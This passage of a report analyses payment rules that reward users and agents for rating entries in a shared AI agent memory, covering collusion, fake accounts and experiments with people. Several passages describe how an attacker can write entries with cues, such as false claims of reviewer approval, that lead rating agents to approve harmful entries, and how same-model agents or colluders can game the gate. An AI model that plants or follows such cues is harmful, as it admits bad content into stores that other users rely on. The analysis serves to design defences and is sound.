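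A third button makes swaps harder to notice. In the earlier example with the answers "helpful", "useless" and "harmful", honest users would call 15 percent of entries useless and 10 percent harmful. If users swapped only those two labels, most ratings would still be "helpful", and the operator would need fairly precise knowledge of the store to notice.

### A feature that raters can see for free

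Raters can also coordinate on something they see in the entry. Gao and colleagues give the example of students who grade each other's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without reading the argument. Other students see the same things, so grading on these features is a good way to match their grades.

Suppose half the entries in a memory are long and half are short, length has nothing to do with quality, and every rater calls long entries helpful and short ones unhelpful. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two raters always agree when they rate the same entry and agree half the time when they rate different entries. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per dollar at stake, compared with 0.18 for honest rating, and they don't have to check anything. No rater gains by being the only honest one, because a rater's experience with an entry does not predict whether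 it is long.

The other rules have the same weakness. The table gives average payments in the running example. For the determinant rule, they are for a batch of four entries.

| Payment rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone says "helpful" | Everyone follows length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output agreement, $1 per match | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $1.54 and $2.62 for matches | 1.41 | 1.54 | 2.08 |
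| Dasgupta and Ghosh, $1 at stake | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Squared determinant | 0.13 | 0 | 1.00 |

The feature does not have to divide the store evenly. If a share f of the entries has it, following it earns 2f(1 − f) under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which is more than honesty earns for any f between 10 and 90 percent. When 95 percent of entries are sound, honesty earns less, so a feature found in 3 percent of entries is enough. Raters don't have to agree perfectly about the feature either. With an even split, following it earns more than honesty if each rater correctly judges whether an entry has it more than 80 percent of the time.

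An operator may not be able to tell from the totals that the ratings carry no information. For example, if raters say "helpful" about entries that contain code and "unhelpful" about the quarter that don't, 75 percent of ratings will be "helpful", the same as with honest raters. Each rater will earn 0.375, about twice as much as for rating honestly.

Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every rule that compares raters only with one another and does not require knowledge of how their experiences are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which all raters would be better off reporting an easily observed feature than reporting honestly. The proof starts with any pattern of experiences that raters would report honestly under the rule, and constructs a situation in which an easily observed feature follows the same pattern of probabilities. Reports of either then have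 the same probabilities, so the rule pays the same for both, but raters who report the feature save the effort of checking.

Even if checking takes no effort, no such rule can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. A rule that pays the same for all patterns gives honesty no advantage, and one that pays more for some patterns may pay more for the feature's pattern than for the honest one.

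The theorem allows for stores where honesty earns the most points, which could happen if all the visible features were very rare or hard to judge. The Disagreement Mechanism also gives no points for following a feature that everyone sees identically, because all raters of an entry would then agree. But if half the entries have a feature and each rater judges it correctly nine times out of ten, following it earns 0.083 points, compared with 0.053 for honesty.

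In the later version of their paper, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao and colleagues accept that students in a large class might not settle on the same feature. But they point out that students who each combined several superficial features could still arrive at similar grades.

### Features that an attacker can write

In a shared memory, the person who writes an entry also decides what it looks like. If raters have settled on calling long, well-formatted entries helpful, an attacker can get good ratings for a harmful entry by making it long and well formatted. The rating system would pay strategic raters to approve the entry, and a user who reported the harm would lose money.

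When agents do the rating, the text of the entry is usually in their prompt, so an attacker can add cues that a person would never notice. An entry could falsely state that a reviewer had approved it, in wording copied from entries where this was true. Agents can also coordinate on features too obscure for people. Gao and colleagues note that a hash, a standard calculation that turns any text into a seemingly random number, would divide items evenly. An agent could calculate one in a fraction of a second, while a person would not do so to rate an entry.

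Human users are less exposed to this because they usually see the agent's answer, not the memory entry behind it. They could still coordinate their ratings on the answer's length or tone, which the entry's author can influence but not fully control.

The operator can protect Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule against a known feature, such as length, by comparing only entries that share it. If Ann's and Ben's other entries are also long, raters who follow length will agree on those too and earn nothing. Honest raters will still earn 18 cents. But the operator has to think of each feature in advance, and every feature it adds leaves fewer entries to compare. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing some ratings with a trusted reviewer's.

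### Which equilibrium raters would learn

Raters may not find a better-paid equilibrium even when one exists. Most will probably try something, see what it earns and adjust. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) ask where this process leads.

Feng and colleagues first prove a negative result about learners with no regret, a common model of sensible learners. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it earns on average at least as much as it would have by sticking to any single strategy. For any rule that looks at a fixed number of recent reports, two raters can satisfy this condition without ever becoming honest. In the proof, the raters agree in advance on a sequence of answers that has nothing to do with the entries.

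The second result is more encouraging. Two raters judge the same series of entries under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Each can report honestly, swap the labels, always say "helpful" or always say "unhelpful". Both keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned and are more likely to choose strategies with higher totals. Feng and colleagues prove that the raters end up either both honest or both swapping the labels.

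This happens because blind strategies don't accumulate points. In this version of the rule, the deduction always uses the peer's previous rating. Someone who always says "helpful" gains a point if the peer says "helpful" now and loses a point if the peer said it last time. Each gain is cancelled by a loss in the next round, so the total stays between −1 and 1.

The totals for honesty and swapping always add up to zero, so at any time at least one of them is zero or higher. Each rater therefore keeps trying one or the other. If one rater leans towards honesty and the other towards swapping, both lose points and eventually change course. Once both lean the same way, both gain points and lean further that way.

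In a revised version, Feng and colleagues correct the theorem by adding the condition that, as one strategy pulls ahead, the chance of trying another must fall quickly enough. Without this condition, the probability that raters choose the same strategy still approaches 100 percent, but they may never stop occasionally choosing another.

The revision also withdraws much of the support the simulations seemed to provide. The code used probabilities that violated one of the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of success included raters who had settled on the same answer regardless of the entry. The simulations ran for 800 rounds, and the theorem does not say how many rounds raters need. Few users will rate 800 entries, though agents might.

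More importantly, the model does not let raters base their ratings on a visible feature, such as an entry's length. Suppose some raters in a large group rate by length and the rest are honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, rating by length earns 0.5 times the share of raters who do it, and honesty earns 0.18 times the share who are honest. Rating by length therefore earns more once about 26 percent of raters do it. In a store with 95 percent sound entries, the threshold is about 10 percent. A fairly small group could therefore draw raters who learn from their earnings away from honesty, even though blind agreement would not tempt them.

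With the payments of $1.54 and $2.62, a disappointed user earns more by pressing "helpful" if more than 39 percent of raters always do so, and a satisfied user earns more by pressing "unhelpful" if more than 28 percent always press that. Lazy raters could easily make up 39 percent of users in a system with a convenient thumbs-up button.

Frongillo and colleagues, who showed how ratings drift under output agreement, find that ratings stay informative under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule if experiences follow a bell curve. The raters' cutoff for "helpful" moves to the point where half of all experiences count as helpful, and it returns there after a disturbance. The operator therefore cannot choose the standard. If it wanted only serious failures to count as "unhelpful", raters would gradually become stricter than it had asked.

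As a remedy, Frongillo and colleagues suggest collecting ratings on three levels, such as low, medium and high, which the operator then converts into two. In their model, this lets the operator choose between several stable cutoffs.

### Is honesty the obvious choice?

People often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Thomas Schelling observed that strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place tend to pick the same landmark, and game theorists call such a choice focal. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett use the word more narrowly, for an equilibrium that pays every rater strictly more than any other equilibrium does. Honesty could be focal in Schelling's sense without being the equilibrium that pays raters the most.

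There are good reasons to expect raters to answer honestly. An honest answer is the obvious response to "Did this entry help?", so raters who don't know one another can settle on it without any further agreement. Many people also prefer to tell the truth when lying would earn them only a few cents. The operator can encourage honesty further by telling raters that it pays if others are honest. Kong and colleagues point out that in a laboratory test where raters often gave false reports, the participants saw the payments but nobody had told them this.

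But always pressing "helpful" is an obvious strategy too, and it takes less effort than rating honestly. Raters who would not tell an outright lie may see little wrong with pressing "helpful" when they are unsure. They can also copy a better-paid strategy from a public post without talking to the other raters.

Agents may coordinate even more easily. If most of those rating a shared memory run on the same model with similar instructions, they will probably take similar shortcuts without communicating. Two agents may rate an entry "helpful" because its explanation sounds convincing, and the payment rule would count their agreement as evidence that they had checked it. Using different models as raters would make this less likely, but models trained on similar text may still favor the same features. A more direct precaution is to have the agent rate the entry from the results of the task, such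 as whether its tests passed, without seeing the entry's text.

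## Collusion and fake accounts

Without communicating, raters can all end up giving the same rating regardless of their real opinions. They can also arrange this deliberately, as can one person who runs several accounts. Jurca and Faltings determine which of these schemes an operator can defeat by choosing the payments well.

The risk from collusion depends largely on whether the colluders can follow different instructions and whether they can compensate one another. A public post is enough to get everyone to press "unhelpful", but getting one rater to press "helpful" while the others press "unhelpful" takes a coordinator who knows who the raters are. Compensation is awkward when the rewards are a few cents, or points that users can't transfer, but it happens automatically when one person owns all the accounts.

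| Who colludes | Instructions | Side payments | What the operator's payments can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | The same for all | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy |
| Everyone | Different | No | Other equilibria remain, but none is better for every rater |
| Some | The same for all | No | Honesty was the only equilibrium of this kind in every simulated case |
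| Some | Different | No | If at most half collude, honesty usually pays best whatever the other colluders do |
| Some | One person runs the accounts | Yes | The accounts together report the right total |
| Everyone | Different | Yes | Nothing |

### When everyone colludes

The last row of the table uses the earlier rule for four raters, which pays honest raters $1.82 on average. Three raters can earn $12.37 each by pressing "unhelpful" if the fourth presses "helpful" for a token amount. The fourth has little reason to take part without side payments, but with them the group can split the $37.11 evenly, for $9.28 each. Changing the payments would not help. Because no honest report enters the calculation, the group's earnings don't depend on the truth, and it could find the new combination of reports with the highest total and submit that for every entry.

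When raters can't share the money, the operator has more options, some of them fairly cheap. The $1.82 rule keeps blind agreement from being an equilibrium. The operator could instead let it remain an equilibrium but pay slightly less for it than for honesty, which in the running example reduces the average cost of an honest rating to about $1.30.

All of this requires raters to make their plans before they use the entry. Suppose they talk afterwards instead, and you learn that two of the other three will report "helpful". You then know what each button will pay you, and the same one pays more whether or not the entry helped you. Jurca and Faltings therefore conclude that no payment rule can strictly reward honesty in this case. An operator should ask for a rating right after the task and keep it hidden until the other raters have submitted theirs.

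### How many honest raters it takes

Suppose some raters are honest on principle, but the operator can't tell which. Jurca and Faltings use a variant of the four-report rule that pays the three raters who agree when exactly three of the four do, and pays only a token amount to each rater when all four agree. In the running example, the main payments are again $6.29 for "helpful" and $12.37 for "unhelpful". If all four raters are strategic and don't randomise, this rule has three equilibria: everyone is honest, everyone presses "helpful", or everyone presses "unhelpful".

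Jurca and Faltings argue that one honest rater is enough to remove both blind equilibria, because blind agreement needs all four raters. But in listing the equilibria, they assume that the fourth rater would also switch to whatever pays more, which a rater who is honest on principle would not do. If the other three always press "unhelpful", each gets $12.37 whenever the honest rater reports "helpful", or $9.28 on average, while a colluder who switches to "helpful" gets nothing. With these payments, one honest rater therefore makes blind agreement more profitable. Two honest raters do remove it, because each of the two remaining raters then earns most by being honest, whatever the other does.

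With different payments, one honest rater can be enough to break up collusion among the other three. Suppose unanimous raters get $4.00 each for "unhelpful" or $2.25 each for "helpful". If the other three raters split two to one, the operator pays you for matching the one, $1.50 if that report is "unhelpful" and $0.75 if it is "helpful". Other outcomes pay nothing. Now suppose the three colluders agree always to press "unhelpful". A colluder who had a good experience expects the honest rater to report "helpful" with probability 0.87. Pressing "helpful" is then worth 0.87 × 0.75 = $0.65, while sticking to the plan is worth 0.13 × 4.00 = $0.52, so the colluder does better by breaking the plan. A plan to press "helpful" fails for the same reason, since a colluder who had a bad experience expects $0.92 from breaking it and $0.88 from sticking to it.

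Colluders who can take different roles still have another equilibrium under these payments, in which two always press "unhelpful" and the third rates honestly, but all three earn less that way than if they all rated honestly.

### The one-half limit

An operator might want a stronger guarantee, namely that each colluder does best to be honest whatever the other colluders do. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. Jurca and Faltings give payments that achieve this in the running example when two of the four raters collude:

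| Number of the other three who report "helpful" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for reporting "unhelpful" | $1.575 | $3.575 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment for reporting "helpful" | 0 | 0 | $2.203 | $0.943 |

Take a colluder whom the entry helped. That colluder expects neither of the two honest raters to report "helpful" with probability 0.0385, one of them with probability 0.183, and both with probability 0.7785. Suppose the other colluder presses "unhelpful". Then the bottom row of the table gives, for an honest report,

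0.7785 × 2.203 = $1.715

and the row above it gives, for a false one,

0.0385 × 1.575 + 0.183 × 3.575 = $0.715

If the other colluder presses "helpful", a colluder earns $1.138 by being honest and $0.138 by lying. A colluder earns $1 more by being honest in both cases, and this also holds for a disappointed colluder.

This protection adds little to the cost. When all four raters are honest, each earns $1.25 on average, compared with $1.15 under the cheapest four-report payments that ignore collusion. In a store where 95 percent of entries are sound, protection raises the average from $1.15 to about $1.39, and the largest payment is $8.96.

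Jurca and Faltings prove that no payments can make honesty dominant once more than half of the raters collude. Suppose there are three raters, you collude with one of the other two, and exactly one of their two reports is "helpful". If your partner pressed "unhelpful", the "helpful" report must have come from the honest rater, so the payments have to favour "helpful". If your partner pressed "helpful", the honest rater must have reported "unhelpful", so the payments have to favour "unhelpful". The operator sees the same count in both cases, so it can't set payments that do both. In larger groups, a majority of colluders can offset the honest reports in the same way.

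To measure the cost of protection below that limit, Jurca and Faltings computed payments for groups of 5 to 25 raters in 5,000 randomly generated problems. Each problem had between 2 and 20 possible quality levels, with random probabilities of satisfying a user. Protection cost almost nothing when less than a third of the raters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above a third. Payments that withstood the largest possible coalition existed in 99.98 percent of the problems for groups of 5 and in 96.3 percent for groups of 25. Random problems rarely resemble a well-run memory, where bad entries are scarce, so the one-third figure is a rough guide for an operator.

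### One person with many accounts

Someone who owns two of the four accounts can do slightly better than two separate colluders, because that person knows what happened on both and cares only about the total. If the entry helped on one account and failed on the other, reporting this truthfully earns $2.033 in total under the payments in the table above, while reporting "unhelpful" on both earns $2.046. The gain is only about a cent, but the guarantee no longer holds.

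Jurca and Faltings show that a single honest report is enough to fix this, even if one person owns all the other accounts. Their solution treats those accounts' reports as one forecast of the honest rater's report. With three accounts in the running example, reporting zero, one, two or three good experiences amounts to forecasting "helpful" with probability 0.15, 0.34, 0.86 or 0.90. The operator sets the accounts' payments to add up to that forecast's score under a proper scoring rule. The owner then earns the most by submitting the true number of good experiences, though the reports from individual accounts may be false.

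The payments needed to deter lying are large. Reporting two good experiences when there were three changes the forecast from 0.90 to 0.86, which lowers the owner's score by 0.0017 points under the quadratic rule. To make the lie cost $1, the operator would have to multiply the scores by about 600. Jurca and Faltings also used a computer to search for the cheapest payments in 5,000 random problems, and the cost still grew exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the reports.

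The model also assumes that each account has its own experience with the entry. A person who sets up fake accounts is more likely to use the entry once and rate it three times. After one good experience, that person expects the honest rater to report "helpful" with probability 0.87. The closest forecast that three ratings can produce is 0.86, which takes two "helpful" ratings and one "unhelpful" one. That combination is therefore the person's best choice, and the payments would reward them for reporting a bad experience they never had.

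These results also depend on several other conditions. The operator has to know the prior and the error rates, as with any peer prediction rule, and how many raters are colluding. Payments designed for a coalition of five can fail against a coalition of three, although Jurca and Faltings expect this to matter little in practice. At least some raters must be honest. The colluders must also care only about the payments, which is not true of someone who wants a particular entry admitted and will accept a loss on every account they control.

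### How large a coalition has to be

Many operators would use a standard payment rule without special protection. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, calculate how many raters must collude to profit under such a rule. They study a version of Miller and colleagues' peer prediction in which each rater is paid their average score against all the other raters. If a group agrees always to press "helpful", its members lose money on comparisons with honest raters and gain on comparisons with each other, and a larger group has more of the profitable comparisons.

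In an example with 100 raters under the quadratic scoring rule, Han and colleagues find that about 27 must collude before they benefit, assuming people join if they expect to benefit on average. More cautious people might join only if they would benefit whatever their experience. In that case about 45 must collude, because members who have a bad experience lose the most by hiding it.

With the running example's numbers, the formula gives a collusion threshold of 32 out of 100 raters when 80 percent of entries are sound, 8 when 95 percent are sound, and 2 when 98.5 percent are sound. The honesty margin shrinks as bad entries become rare, so colluders lose very little by rating dishonestly, though the two colluders in the last case would also gain very little. Multiplying all the payments by the same number doesn't change these thresholds, because it increases the colluders' gains and losses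 by the same factor.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays nothing to a group that always presses the same button. But colluders can agree on a secret pattern, such as pressing "helpful" whenever an entry's identifier ends in an even digit. They earn 50 cents per dollar at stake when the system pairs them with each other and nothing when it pairs them with honest raters. Honest raters earn 18 cents. With random pairing, colluders earn more than they would by all rating honestly once 37 of 100 raters take part, or 12 of 100 if 95 percent of entries are sound.

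Random pairing is an important protection against collusion. If 20 of 1,000 raters collude and the system pairs raters at random, a colluder is paired with another colluder about 2 percent of the time, but if users choose which entries to rate, all 20 can rate the same ones. Another protection is to divide raters into groups and let each group's reports affect only people outside it. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of systems in which people judge one another, notes that this stops collusion within a group but not between groups, and concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible.

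Colluders can also weaken other people's incentive to be honest. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that correlated agreement, which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to more than two answers, still rewards honest participants when just under half of the others are hostile, provided that the honest ones are as accurate as possible. In the running example, if a share g of raters swap the labels, an honest rater earns 0.18 × (1 − 2g) per dollar at stake, which is positive until g reaches one half. But with 30 percent hostile raters, the payment falls from 18 cents to about 7, which may be too little to justify the effort of checking.

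When more than half of the reports are false and coordinated, a system that relies on agreement works against honest raters. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme for evaluating language models that pays evaluators for being close to the median report in their batch. In a simulation where half of the reports were false and coordinated, the outlier filter kept 50 malicious reports and only ten honest ones, raising the malicious share from 50 to 83 percent. The result is the same whether the false reports come from many people or from one person with many accounts.

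### Contracts between colluders

Colluders who can pay each other may sign a side contract, agreeing to coordinate their reports and divide the proceeds. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, design payments that make such contracts unprofitable. Their raters are verifiers on a blockchain, who check whether someone carried out a computation such as training a model. Like raters in a well-run memory, these verifiers have an incentive to approve everything without looking, because if nobody cheats, this gives the same answer for less effort.

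Zhao and colleagues guarantee that honesty remains the best choice for each colluding group as long as the share of colluders and malicious verifiers among the other verifiers is at most the incentive margin divided by twice the largest payment or fine. Each rogue verifier can shift someone else's average payment only slightly, so a small number can't use up the margin. An operator should therefore look for payments with a large margin and no extreme amounts.

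In the worked example, the margin is 0.2 and the largest payment is 7.4, so the share is about 1.4 percent. The system would need 149 verifiers to be sure of withstanding a contract between two of them. Few memory entries will ever have that many raters, though smaller groups might also be safe because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The guarantee also assumes that colluders don't pool what they observed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if colluders do, any rule that scores raters in pairs and favours agreement will reward them for all giving the same report, even when their experiences differed. The researchers consider this fairly harmless because at least one colluder still has to do the checking, but it would be more harmful in a memory gate. With independent honest raters, the earlier gate that requires two "helpful" ratings out of three rejects 3 percent of sound entries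 and keeps 6 percent of bad ones. If all three raters copy one person's experience, those figures rise to 10 and 15 percent.

Their result excludes fake accounts. Blockchains limit these by tying voting power to computing power or to money a participant has locked up, but a consumer AI service has no comparable limit. The theorems in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, on peer prediction for language models, cover only a participant who deceives alone. The paper offers initial results on collusion but describes it as needing further research.

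### What a fake account costs

Whether fake accounts are profitable depends on how much they cost. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives a model in which participants share a reward in proportion to the number of identities they hold. If the reward is $10, each identity costs 10 cents and other participants hold three in total, a participant makes a profit of $2.40 with one identity and $3.80 with two. Profit peaks at about $6.84 with 14 identities. Each extra identity mostly takes money from other participants, so the reward attracts far more identities than there are people.

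Payments per rating encourage fake accounts even more, because each extra account brings in new money instead of a larger share of a fixed sum. Under the payments of $1.54 and $2.62, an account that always presses "helpful" without looking earns $1.16 per rating when its peers are honest. A free account that takes an email address and a minute to set up would be worth creating for a single rating. An account with a $20 subscription would earn that back after 18 ratings. Without payments, fake accounts are worth creating only for people who care which entries the agent keeps, but payments give everyone else a reason to create them too.

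Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is much less attractive to people with fake accounts, since a blind account earns nothing on average. Someone who owns 1 percent of all accounts and uses a secret pattern earns about half a cent per dollar at stake. But the rule limits earnings this way only if the operator can also charge raters. If the operator adds a constant so that nobody loses money, every blind rating earns that constant, which is $1.39 when 80 percent of entries are sound and $4.68 when 95 percent are. The operator could instead add up gains and losses over many ratings and pay out only a positive balance. Someone with many accounts could still abandon those with losses and collect from those with gains, so the operator would have to require a long record before the first payout.

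The operator can also make it harder to profit from extra accounts. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), a study of online communities with their own currency, states that a system can't effectively stop people from holding several identities unless it ties each one to something in the real world, such as a credit card. Requiring a card only for payouts would limit how many accounts one person could profit from without affecting ordinary users. Paying in credit that users can't transfer would also help, because one person can use only so much of it. Jurca and Faltings note that ten accounts with a bad reputation on a discussion site are not worth one with a good reputation.

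A company that runs a shared memory for its own staff already has most of these protections. SAP's store limits how often each identity can vote, and employees can't easily create extra identities. If each employee runs several agents, though, the store has to count them as one rater, or an employee could gain votes by starting more agents. In an open store with free accounts, the operator would probably do better to leave ratings unpaid, or to pay only users it has chosen at random and can identify.

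## What happened when these payments were tried

A payment rule can change people's behaviour only if they notice what it rewards and care enough to respond. Users offered a few cents may ignore the payments, misunderstand them, or tell the truth regardless. Researchers have tried several of these rules on real people, and some large online systems have rewarded agreement for years.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

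In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled test of whether people play the honest equilibrium of a peer prediction rule. They recruited 3,533 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including those in a pilot. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games.

In the game's story, some children go trick-or-treating at a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20 percent of the sweets at type A and 70 percent at type B, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays each of them based on everyone's claims. The house corresponds to the memory entry in this report's example, the sweet to a user's experience, and the claim to the rating.

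Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. A comparison group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round.

The four peer prediction versions used the kind of payments that Jurca and Faltings designed. The first two versions compared each claim with one other claim, and the last two compared it with all three others.

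| Version | Payments per round | Average if all are honest | Games that ended in blind agreement | Games that ended with everyone honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, 10 or 30 cents for a mismatch | $0.91 | about 46%, on M&M's | 5% at most |
| 2 | $1.50 for any match, 10 cents for a mismatch | $0.98 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
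| 3 | $1.50 if exactly two of the other three agree with you, 80 cents if all do, 90 cents if none do, 10 cents if one does | $0.91 | under 5%, with three players on one sweet and one on the other | none |
| 4 | If exactly two of the other three agree with you, $1.50 for M&M's or 90 cents for gummy bears; otherwise 10 or 15 cents | $0.50 | under 2%, on M&M's | none |

A single claim does not reveal a player's strategy, because someone who gets M&M's and says so may be honest or may say "M&M's" every time. The researchers therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model used to infer an unseen state from a series of visible actions. In their model, each player follows one of four strategies in each round and occasionally switches. A strategy consists of the probability of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and the probability of claiming them after receiving gummy bears. The researchers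 estimated these probabilities from the data, and most of the resulting strategies were close to "honest", "always M&M's" or "always gummy bears". A simpler method, which checked whether each player's claims matched one strategy up to the last round, gave almost the same results.

In the first version, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so. This spread because of how the payments worked. A player who got gummy bears would lose 33 cents by claiming M&M's if both partners were honest, but would gain 44 cents if one of them always claimed M&M's. With a third of players claiming M&M's from the start, more than half of the honest players would have had at least one such partner.

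The second version paid the same for either match, in the hope that players would not know which sweet to settle on. They settled on gummy bears, which made up 55 percent of all sweets, and said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately. With memory entries, the more common experience is "helpful", so the equivalent would be everyone pressing "helpful".

Versions 3 and 4 mostly prevented blind agreement, but only 20 percent of players in version 3 and 16 percent in version 4 were honest throughout. In version 3, more than half the players used a strategy close to choosing at random, perhaps because they could not work out the payments. Version 4 was a weak test of whether people respond to a reward for honesty. By my calculation from its payments, a player with gummy bears lost only 2 cents by claiming M&M's when everyone else was honest. In version 3 a lie cost 17 cents, so a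 small reward for honesty explains that version's result less well.

With the flat payment, two thirds of the players were honest in every round. This figure is not directly comparable with the last column of the table, which counts groups in which every member was honest. If each player had a two-thirds chance of being honest, independently of the others, 30 percent of groups of three would be entirely honest. But individual players were also far less honest under peer prediction. In version 1, about 15 percent were honest in every round.

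The experiment gave the flat payment an important advantage because telling the truth took no effort. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment rules, makes this point and adds that the repeated rounds made the rules easy to game. To make gaming harder, a memory operator could match raters at random and hide their past ratings. The bonus was also an average over many rounds, so a single false claim in version 1 cost a member of an honest group less than 2 cents in real money.

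Even so, the result gives operators reason for caution when their users already know whether an entry helped. Most of those users might report it honestly without payment, and paying them for matching reports could lead them to stop doing so.

### A bet that makes people look

Payment is more likely to help when raters have to do some work. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested this in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* with a simple payment rule. The operator announces what share of people it expects to answer "yes". Anyone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the expected share, and anyone who answers "no" earns the expected share minus the actual share.

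In the running example, the operator would announce that 75 percent of ratings are "helpful". A satisfied user expects 87 percent of the entry's other users to agree and earns 12 cents per dollar at stake by pressing "helpful". A disappointed user expects 39 percent to press "helpful" and earns 36 cents by pressing "unhelpful". The average is 18 cents, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but each user has to rate only one entry.

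Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets if everybody gives the same answer, which removes the reward for complete blind agreement but not for nearly complete agreement. If 19 out of 20 users always press "helpful", those 19 earn 20 cents each, slightly more than honest raters.

In the first experiment, 210 American students guessed which of two boxes a computer had chosen. The boxes held different mixes of yellow and blue balls. Before each guess, participants could see one ball from the chosen box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a fixed £3.25. A second group could also gain 20p for each right guess or lose 20p for each wrong one, and a third could gain or lose similar amounts by betting on the other participants' guesses.

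Betting on peers made participants 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than the fixed fee did, though this estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points. Payment for correct guesses made them 23 points more likely to count. In all three groups, participants who had seen a ball usually made the guess it suggested. The payments therefore seem to have worked by getting people to look, since most of those who looked were honest anyway.

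The second experiment ran for two weeks with 642 students in Britain. They answered questions about eight ways of breaking Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. Those in the betting group saw how many people had admitted to each one the week before and bet on whether the new figure would be higher or lower.

In surveys that asked whether something had happened at least once, peer betting raised admissions by about 10 points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second, compared with a flat fee. Showing people the previous week's figures without a bet had no clear effect. Surveys that asked whether it had happened at least twice showed no such difference.

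Nobody knows what the students had really done, so Baillon and colleagues treated more admissions as a sign of more honesty. This is reasonable for mildly embarrassing behaviour, but admissions could also have risen because anyone who expected a rise could make money by answering "true", whatever they had done.

Unlike the trick-or-treat game, neither experiment let people play repeatedly with the same partners. A memory store with regular raters would give them more chances to learn which answers pay.

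### Telling people that honesty pays

In most experiments on truth serums, the researchers do not explain the payment formula. They tell participants that a scientific method will score their answers and that they will earn the most by telling the truth. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because it can work even if the researchers have no such payment rule.

The best-known example is a 2012 survey of psychologists at American universities about ten questionable research practices. About 2,150 people responded. Half were told that a charity of their choice would receive a larger donation if their answers scored as more truthful under a truth serum. In the control group, the donation did not depend on the answers.

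Across the nine practices other than faking data, the average admission rate was 36.6 percent with the truth serum and 33.0 percent without it. The gap was larger for some of the less defensible practices. For example, 35 percent admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27 percent without the truth serum. Admissions of faking data rose from 0.6 to 1.7 percent, but so few people admitted it that the increase could be due to chance.

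Lehmann points out that the survey also included a question about what share of offenders would admit their behaviour, so the researchers expected some respondents to lie. But the truth serum's guarantee that honesty pays holds only if the other respondents are honest. The higher admission rates show that the promise affected people's answers, but not that the formula gave them a good reason to be honest.

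Other experiments in Lehmann's review used questions with known correct answers. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying people for each name they claimed to recognise led them to claim more invented names. Telling them that honesty would maximise their truth serum score removed almost all of this effect. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec didn't tell participants this but showed them their score after each answer, and participants gradually claimed fewer invented names. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the truth serum itself can teach people to be honest.

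Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating money to a public good. In a hypothetical vote, 81 percent were in favour, compared with 40 percent in a real one. The hypothetical figure fell to 66 percent when the students were scored with a Bayesian truth serum and promised that honesty pays. Warning them that people tend to overstate their generosity worked just as well.

A memory operator could make a similar promise in its rating form, but should do so only if the promise is true. Under many of these rules, it is true only while most other raters are honest. Users who discovered that pressing "helpful" every time paid more would have reason to distrust the operator's other instructions too. Lehmann raises the same concern about experiments that rely heavily on this method.

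Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these rules is "sparse and generally weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The main obstacle is that most of the rules are too complicated to explain. However, two studies, one in a class where students graded each other and one with online workers, explained the basic features of a peer truth serum and found small but statistically significant improvements in data quality.

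Researchers have also used the scores without paying anyone. J. Wang and colleagues, whose work Lehmann reviews, applied five peer prediction rules to old forecasting data, kept the 10 percent of forecasters with the highest scores and combined their forecasts. This slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. A memory gate could similarly give more weight to raters with high scores. However, those forecasters did not know they would be scored this way, and raters who did know could try to raise their scores.

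The evidence is also mixed for the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original results, but in a new study they found that the rule did not significantly improve on a majority vote.

### Reports about neighbours in India

The strongest evidence for a truth serum comes from field experiments in which people had a reason to lie. Roth and Rigol ran the first, described in *Paying for the Truth* (2016). They asked Indian farmers to report on their neighbours and told them the reports would decide who won cash prizes. When the farmers weren't paid for accuracy, they favoured family and friends. Payments under Witkowski and Parkes's robust truth serum and similar methods improved the reports about as much as payments based on checking them later.

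*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) reports a later, larger experiment with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, a city in western India. The researchers put neighbours into groups of about five and asked each person to rank everyone in the group, including themselves, on measures such as future profits and household income. They gave $100 grants to a randomly chosen third of the participants to see how well people could predict business success.

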